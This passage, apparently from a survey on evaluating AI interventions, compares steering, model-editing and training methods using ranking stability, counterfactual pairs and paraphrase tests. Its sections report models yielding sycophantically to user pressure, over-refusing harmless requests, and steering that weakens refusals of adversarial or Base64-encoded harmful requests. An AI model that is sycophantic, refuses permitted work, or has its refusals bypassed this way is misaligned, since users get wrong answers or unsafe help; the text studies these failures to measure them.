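|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to the other languages, 2B model | 15 | 0.62 | 8 | 0.79 |
| English to the other languages, 9B model | 3 | 0.92 | 2 | 0.95 |
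| 2B model to 9B model, in English | 35 | 0.10 | 23 | 0.41 |

Moving to the larger model changed the ranking much more than changing the language did, even though Yang and colleagues rebuilt the interventions and chose new strengths for the larger model. On concept gain, the order on one model barely predicts the order on the other. This may be partly because they applied single-layer methods at layer 20 in both models, which is late in the small model and near the middle of the large one.

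The ranking by overall score is more stable than the ranking by concept gain, probably because the overall score was used to choose the strengths. For example, ReFT-r1's best strength was 1.0 on the small model and 1.6 on the large one, and it rose from 12th to 5th on concept gain. But the higher strength also made its answers much less relevant, and it went from 10th to 11th on the overall score. A ranking by concept gain alone therefore partly reflects how the strength chosen for each method happened to balance a strong effect against a relevant answer.

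A-PSR has the highest overall score on both models, in English and in the other languages. Simple Prompt Steering overtakes it in concept gain on the larger model, but only by 0.04 on a two-point scale. The top of this ranking is therefore much more stable than the rest.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the strengths on the full set of English evaluation prompts, which may make the English scores slightly optimistic. They did not use the other languages to choose strengths. Luck probably had little influence on the choice, because each method had at most 14 strengths to choose from, and for nearly all methods each strength's score was an average over 5,000 answers. If the scores of single answers had a standard deviation of 0.7 and ρ were 0.8, the English scores would be inflated by less than 0.01.

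### Comparing methods at every strength

When methods are compared at a single strength, the result depends on how the experimenter chose that strength. Yang and colleagues also plotted a trade-off curve for each adjustable method, with one point for every strength they tried. The horizontal axis shows how clearly the concept appears in the answers, and the vertical axis shows the side effects. They measured side effects with eleven scores, including general knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. They divided each score's decline from the unsteered model by the score's full range, then averaged the results. A value of 0.10 means an average decline of ten percentage points.

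On such a plot, one method clearly beats another if it has a point with a stronger effect and fewer side effects. No activation steering method beat Prompt Steering in this way on either model. Every activation steering method that produced a stronger effect than Prompt Steering also had more side effects, so the result does not mean that prompting is better at everything. A-PSR, for example, expressed the concept more strongly, with a gain of 1.30 on the larger model, but its side effects averaged 0.12.

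A-PSR beats Prompt Steering on the overall score, which counts only relevance and fluency as side effects. When Yang and colleagues included more kinds of side effects, A-PSR no longer had a clear advantage. The comparison also favored the steering methods, because most of them had 14 chances to beat a single version of the prompt.

An average of eleven scores depends on the weight of each. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a million random sets of weights and checked how often no other method scored higher than Prompt Steering. When every set of weights was equally likely, this happened more than 99.8% of the time on both models. When they favoured sets that put most of the weight on a few scores, it happened 89% of the time on the smaller model and 92% on the larger. So someone who cares about only one or two kinds of damage might still find a steering method that suits them better than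 prompting.

Trade-off curves let researchers compare methods without first choosing a strength, but anyone who uses a method still has to choose a strength. The curves also leave out other settings, such as the layer and learning rate, which Yang and colleagues fixed in advance.

### AlgoPerf: held-out variants for training algorithms

Researchers who compare training algorithms, such as the optimisers that Cooper and colleagues tested, have dealt with similar problems for longer. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) present AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how quickly an algorithm can train a network to a target score. Each test, or workload, combines a dataset, a network and a target. To discourage algorithms that suit only the eight published workloads, they also designed three variants of each, with small changes to the network.

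*Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first competition. In the main contest, each of the 11 algorithms used one set of possible settings for all workloads and had five tries per workload. After the entries were final, the organisers drew six workload variants at random. If an algorithm failed on a variant, it also lost its score on the original workload.

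This rule cancelled seven scores, about 8% of the total. In six cases, the algorithm reached the target on the variant but took more than four times as long as the fastest competitor. In the seventh, an error occurred before the first evaluation. Without the variants, the ranking would have been nearly the same. The only change Kasimbeg and colleagues mention is that CASPR Adaptive and Amos, which finished next to each other in the lower half, would have swapped places.

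They recommended replacing the six variants with one or two extra workloads, because the variants required a lot of computing and engineering work. But they also noted that the variants may have helped before the contest began, by deterring people from entering algorithms that suited only the published workloads. Their recommendation may not apply to AI interventions. Every AlgoPerf entry had to do well on eight different workloads with the same list or range of settings, which already made it hard to fit any one of them, whereas an intervention tuned only on TruthfulQA has not had to do well on anything else.

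### How much a shared setting costs

The latest AlgoPerf results include a comparison of frozen and retuned settings. In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) tried 100 combinations of settings for each of four algorithms on nine workloads. They scored speed as the time allowed divided by the time needed to reach the target, so a score of 2 means reaching it in half the time allowed. For each algorithm, they compared the best single combination for all nine workloads (frozen) with the best combination for each workload (retuned).

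| Algorithm | Number of settings | Best for each workload | Best shared combination | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 5 | 1.97 | 0.93 | 47% |
| NAdamW | 3 | 1.51 | 0.99 | 66% |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 1.40 | 0.58 | 42% |
| DiLoCo | 4 | 1.28 | 0.79 | 61% |

Muon is the fastest algorithm when tuned on each workload, but NAdamW is slightly faster when every workload must use the same combination of settings. AdEMAMix and DiLoCo also change places, so two of the six pairs are reversed and τ is 0.33. That value is not very informative with only four algorithms, but all four are much slower with a single combination. The algorithms with more settings kept less of their speed. This is consistent with extra settings allowing a closer fit to each workload, though four algorithms are too few to establish a pattern.

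The retained shares are probably somewhat too low, because picking the best of 100 combinations separately on each of the nine workloads can inflate each best score through luck. The shared combination is chosen by its average score across all nine, where lucky and unlucky results partly cancel.

Settings can fail to carry over even between similar tasks that use the same dataset. Two of the workloads train different speech recognition networks on the same recordings, yet the learning rates in NAdamW's five best combinations of settings barely overlapped between them, though five combinations is a small sample.

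The same report has a separate leaderboard where each entry had to use one combination for every workload. An entry named after AdEMAMix, which extends the standard algorithm AdamW by adding a long-term average of past updates, came second out of 13. But its settings introduced the average gradually over 500,000 training steps, and the workloads lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000. The average therefore never had much effect, and the entry was essentially a well-tuned version of AdamW. An entry that did use the average came 12th. It needed 27% of the allowed time on language modelling, compared with 38% for the baseline, but did poorly on other workloads.

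Cooper and colleagues found that Adam caught up with rival optimizers at a setting that made it behave like one of them. Similarly, if a search over steering strengths includes very low ones, a method that harms the model at every useful strength can still match the unmodified model's score by barely changing the model. A ranking therefore needs to include the strengths that produced it.

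## Counterfactual sets, where the right answer changes

Each item in a counterfactual set is an item from the original benchmark with one fact or condition changed so that a different response becomes correct. The rest of the item stays the same, whereas a new benchmark, language or model changes many things at once, which can make it hard to tell why a method dropped in the ranking.

Suppose a quiz about popular myths asks whether a person on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye, and the correct answer is no. Swapping the places to ask whether a person on the Great Wall can see the Moon changes the answer to yes, but keeps the topic, format and nearly all the words the same. An intervention that only makes the model say "no" more often will score higher on the original question and lower on the swapped one. Steering and contrastive decoding can both have this effect.

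### Contrast sets and revised reviews

Two projects from around 2020 popularized the idea in language research. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts, usually the dataset's creators, to edit test items from ten datasets by hand. Most edits took one to three minutes. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set, and a model's contrast consistency is the share of sets in which it gets every item right.

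In one dataset, the task is to judge whether a sentence correctly describes two pictures. A strong model of the time scored 76.4% on the original items and 61.1% on the edited ones, but got every item right in only 30.1% of the sets. For telling praise from criticism in film reviews, the three figures were 93.8%, 84.2% and 77.8%. The shares of fully correct sets are not comparable between the two datasets, because the picture sets had about two edits for each original and the review sets had one.

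Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, mainly wanted better training data. They paid online workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones and vice versa. Workers had to make the text fit the new label, keep it coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes" into "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

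A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of the originals correctly but only 55.7% of the revised ones, where guessing would give about 50%. When trained on the revised reviews instead, the same network classified 89.1% of the revised reviews correctly but only 62.5% of the originals. Training on both gave 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on revised reviews. So the revised reviews had regularities of their own, and a model could learn to depend on those too.

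### How a mirrored set reverses a ranking

Take an invented benchmark of yes-or-no questions in which every correct answer is "no", and a mirrored set in which every correct answer is "yes". Methods A and B get these percentages right:

| Method | Originals | Mirrored items | Average | Both members of a pair right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 30 | 60 | 20 to 30 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 75 | 50 to 70 |
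| Always "no" | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 50 | 50 | 50 | about 25 |

A scores higher on the original benchmark, and B scores higher on the average. B also scores higher if a method gets credit only for pairs in which it answers both items correctly. The last column gives ranges for A and B because their accuracies on the two sets don't determine how many pairs they get fully right. A is wrong on 10% of the originals and 70% of the mirrored items. If those errors never fall in the same pair, A gets at least one item wrong in 80% of the pairs and earns credit for 20%. If the errors overlap as much as possible, A gets at least one item wrong in 70% of the pairs and earns credit for 30%.

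A method that always says "no" has the same expected average as one that tosses a coin, but its pair score is zero. The two scores can also rank methods differently. A method with 95% on the originals and 60% on the mirrored items would average 77.5%, ahead of B. But it can get at most 60% of the pairs right, while B may get up to 70%.

A simple model from the study of perception separates a real improvement from a shift towards one answer:

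accuracy on originals = Φ(s + b)

accuracy on mirrored items = Φ(s − b)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The sensitivity s measures how well the method tells the two kinds of question apart, and b measures its bias towards "no". Method A has a sensitivity of about 0.38 and a bias of 0.90, while method B has a sensitivity of 0.68 and a bias of 0.16. If someone steers B harder and this only raises its bias, to 0.90, its score on the originals rises from 80% to 94% and its score on the mirrored items falls from 70% to 41%. Anyone choosing the steering strength on the originals would pick the stronger setting, although the model tells the questions apart no better.

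Equal weights suit a user who meets original and counterfactual questions equally often. If more than 80% of the questions in use resembled the originals, A would give more correct answers than B. The pair score suits someone who wants to know whether the method responds to the changed fact, whatever the mix of questions.

### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

Many interventions aim to make models less sycophantic, or less ready to tell users what they want to hear. A common test checks whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user objects, but a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether a model changes its answer when it should.

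They first put a question to the model without any comment. In the pressure condition, the user then suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure, but offers no reason. In the evidence condition, the model gets a short note that supports the correct answer. Ma and colleagues define two rates:

unsupported-yielding rate = correct first answers that turn wrong under pressure ÷ all correct first answers

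rational-updating rate = wrong first answers that turn correct after evidence ÷ all wrong first answers

The first rate should be low and the second high. A model that always sticks to its first answer scores zero on both. The two rates use different questions, because the model has to start out right for one and wrong for the other, so this is a mirrored test of a behaviour rather than a set of matched pairs. Ma and colleagues also measured updating with the note presented either as a reference or as the user's own opinion.

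The study tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, PopQA (questions about little-known people, places and works), EX-FEVER (claims to judge true or false) and AQuA (mathematical word problems). Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure, averaged over the datasets, and Qwen3-8B gave up 17.1%. When given a reference note, the models corrected between 53.7% and 64.1% of their wrong answers. All four corrected fewer when the same note was presented as the user's opinion.

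Ma and colleagues then trained the models by direct preference optimisation, which fine-tunes a model on preferred and rejected responses. One version taught a model only to resist pressure, while a joint version also taught it to accept evidence. The table shows the percentage-point changes for Llama-3.1-8B on held-out questions.

| Dataset | Training | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, user's opinion |
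|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | resist pressure | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| TruthfulQA | joint | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| PopQA | resist pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| PopQA | joint | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER | resist pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| EX-FEVER | joint | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA | resist pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
| AQuA | joint | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

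On EX-FEVER, training to resist pressure cut yielding by 32.9 points, compared with 26.4 for joint training, but it also cut updating by about 50 points. Measuring only yielding would therefore make it look like the better method. On the separate questions used to build the training data, the untrained model had corrected 79.9% of its wrong answers when given a reference note and 56.4% when given the user's opinion, so a 50-point drop removes most of its ability to update. Joint training achieved about four-fifths of the reduction in yielding without reducing updating. EX-FEVER is an especially hard case because a claim has only two possible verdicts. Giving in to pressure and accepting evidence both mean switching to the other verdict, so training a model never to switch suppresses both.

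On PopQA, training only against pressure improved all three rates, so the conflict is not inevitable. Joint training didn't always help, and on AQuA it made Llama-3.1 yield more often. Across the 16 combinations of model and dataset, joint training improved every rate in nine and improved some while worsening others in seven. Training only against pressure reduced yielding in 12 combinations, but in nine of those it worsened at least one updating rate. It increased yielding on all four datasets for Qwen3-8B, which rarely yielded to begin with.

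These counts treat every change as real, however small. In one of the seven mixed results for joint training, Gemma-3-4B on EX-FEVER, yielding fell by 15.4 points, one updating rate rose by 4.9 and the other fell by only 0.5, which is hardly a failure. The loss of about 50 points on EX-FEVER is harder to dismiss, because the test had 1,000 claims and the model initially got several hundred of them wrong.

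The evidence in these tests always supported the correct answer. A model that followed every note it was given would therefore get a perfect updating rate. Detecting this would require a further condition with misleading notes.

### Steering along two overlapping directions

Ma and colleagues also tried activation steering, but only on TruthfulQA. They computed a yielding vector from the average change in activations when the user applies pressure, and an updating vector from the average change when evidence arrives. In all 16 combinations of model and dataset, the two vectors pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine between 0.40 and 0.84 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). At a cosine of 0.6, pushing the activations 10 units against yielding also pushes them 6 units against updating.

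Some of this similarity may come from the shared baseline. Ma and colleagues measured both changes from a conversation with no follow-up message, so each vector includes the effect of adding any message at all on the activations.

To separate the behaviours, they removed from each vector the part that lies along the other:

v_y⊥ = v_y − (v_y · v_u ÷ ‖v_u‖²) v_u

Here v_y is the yielding vector and v_u the updating vector, and swapping them in the formula gives the corrected updating vector. A steering configuration counted as selective if it didn't increase yielding and improved both updating rates. Of 36 configurations, 5 were selective with the original vectors and 10 with the corrected ones, though on Llama-3.1 the number fell from 2 to 1.

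The test set had about 120 questions, so each gain comes from only a few of them. In the best configuration for Llama-3.1, yielding fell by 9.4 points (five questions), and the updating rates rose by 4.5 points (three questions) and 1.5 points (one question). Ma and colleagues present the best configurations as an upper bound on what steering achieved and describe the experiment as preliminary. The rise from 5 to 10 selective configurations is suggestive at most.

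### Less refusal of harmless requests

Safety training can cause over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering can reduce over-refusal, but a steering vector that makes the model comply with everything would also score well on a benchmark of harmless requests. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) therefore also tests five steering methods on requests that a model should refuse.

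The table shows the five methods' results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points. Without steering, the model complied with 84% of the harmless requests and had a safety score of 97% on the harmful ones. Four of the methods appeared in the AXBENCH and SteerScope comparisons. The fifth, PartialOR, removes a direction associated with mistaken refusals after making it closer to perpendicular to one associated with justified refusals.

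| Method | Compliance with harmless requests | Safety on harmful requests | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| PartialOR | +9 | −3 | +6 |
| Difference in means | +8 | −4 | +4 |
| ReFT-r1 | +5 | −3 | +2 |
| SSV | +4 | +1 | +5 |

The linear probe ranks first on harmless requests and last on the sum of the two columns. The sum is a rough guide, since the columns are scored differently and gaps of a point or two could be noise, but the probe's 10-point loss of safety was statistically significant. On the other three models, the methods mostly preserved refusals of ordinary harmful requests. Only three methods caused significant losses there, all on Llama-3.2-3B.

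That result is less reassuring than it looks, because Goyal and Daumé had tuned for it. They used 100 validation examples to choose each method's strength and position, maximising compliance with harmless requests minus compliance with harmful ones. When they tested harmful requests in an adversarial form, which they had not used in tuning, every method made every model less safe than it was without steering. They also built most of the vectors both with and without examples of justified refusals, and the results were similar, so including those examples did not solve the problem.

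### Neighbouring facts in model editing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a model-editing benchmark with a built-in check of this kind. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false statement to insert into the model, for example that the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English. Because the statements are false, any change clearly comes from the edit. Most records also have roughly ten prompts on neighbouring facts about other people for whom the old answer is true. After the Darrieux edit, the model should still give French as Montesquieu's native language, and if it answers "English", the edit has spread too far.

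Meng and colleagues count an edit as successful when the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. For neighbouring facts they require the reverse. These are their percentages for GPT-J, a model from 2021:

| Method | Edited fact | Same fact, reworded | Neighbouring facts | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |
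| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 63.2 |

ROME is the paper's own method, and MEND uses a second network that learns to compute edits. Plain fine-tuning ranks first on the edited fact but last on the harmonic mean, because it also gave the new answer to nearly 90% of the neighbouring prompts. An ordinary average would have hidden some of this drop by putting fine-tuning at 69.0, just above MEND at 68.3.

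Even this check depends on how the prompts are set up. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, put the edited statement in front of each neighbouring prompt, so that the model read that Darrieux's mother tongue is English just before the question about Montesquieu. On GPT-J, the score of MEMIT, a successor to ROME, fell from 82% to 40%, and ROME's fell from 79% to 33%. Constrained fine-tuning fell only from 79% to 54% and ranked first. The unedited model also fell, from 83% to 63%, so the harder prompts account for only about 20 of the 42 points MEMIT lost and the 46 ROME lost. Constrained fine-tuning is still not the better editor overall, because it often fails when the edited fact is reworded, and a method that changed nothing would score best on neighbouring facts.

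### Newer tests of editing methods

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine newer methods with an even simpler change. After inserting the statement about Darrieux, they asked the model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The completion should not be "English".

The edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct models, tested on facts from CounterFact, gave the new answer to 96–98% of ordinary prompts and 67–77% of negated ones. Liu and colleagues also inserted negated statements, such as that a person's mother tongue is not English. When asked what the person's mother tongue is, the models still answered "English" in 76–86% of cases.

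This is partly because these methods adjust the weights so that the activations at the last word of the subject, here "Darrieux", produce the new answer. A language model reads from left to right, so those activations are the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The edit therefore pushes equally towards "English" in both cases, and only later processing can take account of the "not".

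Liu and colleagues propose a corrected score called rectified efficacy, which is how often the model gives the new answer when the edit and prompt match, minus how often it does so when only one of them is negated. MEMIT-LTI, which ranked fifth of nine on the ordinary prompts, ranks first on this score with 26.1 points. The ordinary scores were within three points of each other, so their order meant little. The new order also changes between models. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT-LTI came last on both scores, while RECT fell from first on the ordinary score to seventh on rectified efficacy, and AlphaEdit rose from sixth to first.

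Some of the failure may come from the language models rather than the edits, since even unedited models can mishandle "not" in sentences like these. The failure rate also depends on the dataset. With facts from another dataset, Wiki-Counterfact, the edited Llama models gave the new answer to only 4–8% of the negated prompts.

A larger change in the standing of these methods came from a test that scored the same edits more realistically. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that earlier studies had often supplied the model with the correct beginning of the answer while scoring the next word, and had cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. They let the model write freely after an instruction, and had a second language model judge the whole reply. These are the percentages for Llama-2-7B on questions it had got wrong before editing:

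| Method | Usual scoring | Realistic scoring | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (fine-tuning) | 100.0 | 61.1 | 1 → 1 |
| WISE | 99.8 | 21.6 | 2 → 5 |
| GRACE | 98.3 | 1.2 | 3 → 6 |
| ROME | 95.5 | 58.5 | 4 → 2 |
| MEND | 94.2 | 33.3 | 5 → 4 |
| MEMIT | 92.9 | 55.2 | 6 → 3 |

Seven of the 15 pairs reverse, so Kendall's τ is only 0.07, although the winner stays first and the regret is zero. WISE and GRACE, which store new facts in added components, were among the most advanced methods tested. Yang, Sun and colleagues attribute their fall mainly to models giving the correct answer and then adding wrong information. Testing neighbouring facts would not have revealed this, because the errors were in replies about the edited facts.

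### What can go wrong with the mirrored items

A lower score on mirrored items may only mean that they are harder. Gardner and colleagues checked this by answering some of the items, each person taking items that someone else had written. On film reviews, their accuracy fell by 0.4 points and the model's by 9.6, so difficulty explains little of the model's drop. On a reading task called Quoref, their accuracy fell by 6.8 points and the model's by 15.1, so difficulty may explain a good part of it. When testing interventions, a simple safeguard is to run the unmodified model on both halves and compare how much each method changes the model's scores.

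Small edits can also be artificial. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue that minimal edits tend to produce simplistic changes, so they generate looser rewrites that read more naturally. But a looser rewrite changes more than one thing, which makes a failure harder to interpret. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that editors who rely on simple patterns alter only some of the features that matter. If every mirrored question comes from inserting "not", a method can pass by responding to that word alone.

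Wrong labels are another problem, because they can shrink the gap between interventions. Kaushik and colleagues rejected about 2% of the revised reviews, and discarded about 9% of the data in a second task, on whether one sentence follows from another. Suppose 10% of the labels on the mirrored items in the invented example are wrong at random. B's score falls from 70% to 66% and A's rises from 30% to 34%. B's lead shrinks from 40 points to 32, which is still large, but a lead of two or three points could become too small to distinguish from noise.

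A mirrored set is no longer an independent check once someone has tuned on it. Tuning on mirrored items is often a good idea because it removes the reward for pushing the model towards one answer, but the experimenter then needs other pairs for the final test, preferably with a different kind of edit. Both members of a pair must stay on the same side of the split, like any other near-duplicates, and the bootstrap should resample whole pairs. Even on fresh pairs, a good result is limited evidence. Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong, but nobody can write enough edits to confirm that it is correct.

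## Rewording, prompt format and sampling temperature

People ask the same question in different words, label the options with numbers instead of letters, and run models with more or less randomness in the output. None of this changes the correct answer, so ideally the same intervention should still work best. These variations test whether a model's answer stays the same, unlike mirrored items, where the answer should change.

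### Writing and checking the rewordings

For a large benchmark, experimenters usually have a language model write the paraphrases. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, asked GPT-4o mini for five versions of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. They told it to preserve the meaning, avoid negations and make every version different. They did not change the answer options or their order.

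A rewording can accidentally change the correct answer. If "What do plants need most for photosynthesis?" becomes "What do plants need for photosynthesis?", several options may be right. The safest check is to have people answer both versions without seeing the answer key, and to discard any pair on which their answers differ. A second language model can do this more cheaply. It shouldn't be the model under test, because that would remove the questions on which rewording changes that model's answers.

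Lunardi and colleagues checked only indirectly that their rewordings kept each question's meaning, and say they still plan manual checks. Average accuracy was 54% on both the first and the fifth rewording, so the later versions were no worse than the earlier ones. Models also gave more distinct answers to a question as the number of versions grew. This is weak evidence that the meaning survived, because the number of distinct answers can't fall as versions are added, and rewordings that changed the meaning would raise it too.

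### Paraphrase consistency

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, define a simple measure of stability. The experimenter writes k rewordings of a question, collects one answer to each, and calculates

paraphrase consistency = number of rewordings that give the most common answer ÷ k

If five rewordings produce the answers B, B, B, C and A, the consistency is 3/5. The lowest possible value for k rewordings is 1/k, when every answer is different. The model's score is the average over all questions. Flouro and Chadwick have the model always pick its most probable next token, so any disagreement comes from the wording and not from chance.

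Consistency across rewordings does not measure correctness. Flouro and Chadwick asked a very small model, in ten different wordings, which planet is the largest. It named Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and others, for a consistency of 0.2. After they compressed the model, it answered "the sun" six times, which raised its consistency to 0.6. A steering vector that makes a model answer "no" to everything gives it a perfect consistency of 1.

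Testing the ranking therefore also requires each method's accuracy in each wording and the share of questions it gets right in every wording. Suppose two methods both score 80% on each of five wordings. If one always fails on the same questions, it gets 80% of all questions right in every wording, while if the other fails on a different fifth each time, it gets no question right in every wording.

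### Thirty-four models on reworded benchmarks

Lunardi and colleagues used their rewordings to test 34 language models on six benchmarks. Four cover science or general knowledge (ARC-C, MMLU, OpenBookQA and SciQ), RACE tests reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage. The models gave more than one answer across the original question and its five rewordings for an average of 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

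They made 1,000 versions of each benchmark by picking one of the six wordings at random for every question. Most models scored lower on these versions than on the original. On MMLU, 28 did worse, five stayed about the same and one improved. These counts don't measure the size of the falls, and even a very small fall would count, because with about 14,000 questions the random choice of wording moves a model's MMLU score by only a fraction of a point.

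The ranking of the models hardly changed. Kendall's τ between the original order and the order by median score on the reworded versions was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks. With 34 models and no ties, a τ of 0.9 means about 28 of the 561 pairs of models are in reversed order. Like inflation from tuning, a fall in scores leaves the ranking intact if it affects every model about equally.

This is less reassuring for interventions, because the models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, whereas several steering methods applied to one model may differ by only a few points. Four of the weakest models also had identical scores on all six benchmarks, as if each always chose the same option. Rewording would barely change the score of a model that did that.

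It is unclear why the scores fell. The models may have seen the original questions in training and partly memorised them. If so, older benchmarks should show more falls. Lunardi and colleagues found a weak correlation in that direction (−0.33), but with six benchmarks it was not statistically significant. Some rewordings may also be harder to understand than the originals.

### FaithSteer-BENCH: one strength for every prompt

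In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply similar checks to steering itself. They choose a steering strength on ordinary prompts, then keep it fixed while they change the prompts. They compare four ways of building a steering vector on eight behaviours, including hallucination and refusal. Each question has two options, and the score is the average probability the model gives to the option showing the target behaviour.

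Two of the methods are CAA, which uses the mean difference, and a simplified version of ITI. The simplified version fits a probe to the activations of a whole layer and adds the probe's direction to the residual stream. It does not select attention heads, so its results may not apply to the original method. The other two methods use principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most.

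To choose a strength, Ding and colleagues set aside calibration questions from several datasets and score every candidate strength on each dataset. They then pick

α* = the strength with the highest q-quantile of its scores across the datasets

Suppose a strength of 1 scores 0.58, 0.60, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.66 on five datasets, and a strength of 2 scores 0.45, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85. With q at 0.5, the rule compares the medians, 0.62 and 0.70, and picks the strength of 2. With q at 0.25, it compares the second-lowest scores, 0.60 and 0.55, and picks the strength of 1. A low q therefore favours strengths that work tolerably well on almost every dataset. If two strengths are nearly tied, Ding and colleagues prefer the one whose neighbouring strengths also score well, because an isolated high score is more likely to be luck.

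For CAA, the search covered nine strengths from −2 to 2 and selected 1 on all four models in the main results. For ITI, it covered 14 strengths from −2 to 24 in steps of 2 and selected 20 on three models and 2 on Gemma-7B. Because 2 was the smallest positive strength in the ITI search, a finer grid might have found a better one for Gemma-7B.

Each method then faces three pass-or-fail tests, called gates:

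- **Control.** On ordinary prompts, the score must be at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 above the unsteered model's. Accuracy must rise by at least 0.05, and a measure of how much the effect varies between questions must not exceed 0.020.
- **Utility.** Average accuracy on four general benchmarks must not fall by more than 0.02.
- **Robustness.** The score under stress, divided by the score on ordinary prompts, must be at least 0.80 in the worst stress condition.

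There are six stress conditions:

| Condition | What changes |
|---|---|
| Role | A preamble says that an AI governance body is evaluating the model |
| Standpoint | An instruction says never to coordinate with other AI systems and always to side with humans |
| Template | The options are 1 and 2 instead of A and B |
| Language | The question is in Chinese |
| Base64 | The question is in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols |
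| Few examples | The vector comes from only 5%, 10% or 15% of the example pairs |

Some of these conditions change more than the wording. The standpoint instruction can conflict with the behaviour the vector promotes, so a changed answer may only mean that the model followed the user's instruction. The last condition changes the intervention and keeps the prompt the same.

Only CAA and ITI on the refusal dataset went through all six conditions. No combination of model and method passed the control gate. CAA passed the utility gate on all four models and ITI failed it on all four, with accuracy losses of 5 to 11 points. Only CAA on Gemma-7B passed the robustness gate.

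That single pass is misleading. The table shows refusal scores on ordinary prompts and on Base64-encoded prompts, which had the worst or tied for the worst score in every case.

| Model | CAA, ordinary → Base64 | Share kept | ITI, ordinary → Base64 | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 → 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.77 → 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.75 → 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.75 → 0.49 | 0.65 |
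| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 → 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.65 → 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.58 → 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.64 → 0.46 | 0.72 |

Guessing between two options scores about 0.5, so every combination fell roughly to chance. CAA on Gemma passed only because it started at 0.58, already close to chance. A method that drops from 0.60 to 0.50 passes because it keeps 83% of its score, while one that drops from 0.70 to 0.55 keeps 79% and fails, even though it is still above chance. Dividing the remaining gain over the unsteered model by the original gain would be fairer.

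The stress tables don't include scores for the unsteered models, so it's impossible to tell whether steering stopped working in Base64 or these fairly small models couldn't read the question.

### Did a new template reverse CAA and ITI?

The hallucination dataset seems to show a ranking that depends on the labels of the options. These are the average scores with the options labelled A and B and then 1 and 2:

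| Model | CAA, letters | ITI, letters | CAA, numbers | ITI, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

On both Llama models, ITI leads with letters and CAA leads with numbers. CAA stays ahead on the other two models, though by only 0.01 on Qwen. If the reversals were real, an experimenter who tested with letters would recommend the wrong method to someone whose prompts use numbers.

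Whether they are real depends on the number of questions. Ding and colleagues' single-run accuracies on this dataset are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests they used 50 questions. The dataset comes from the original CAA paper, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), which also used 50 held-out test questions per behaviour.

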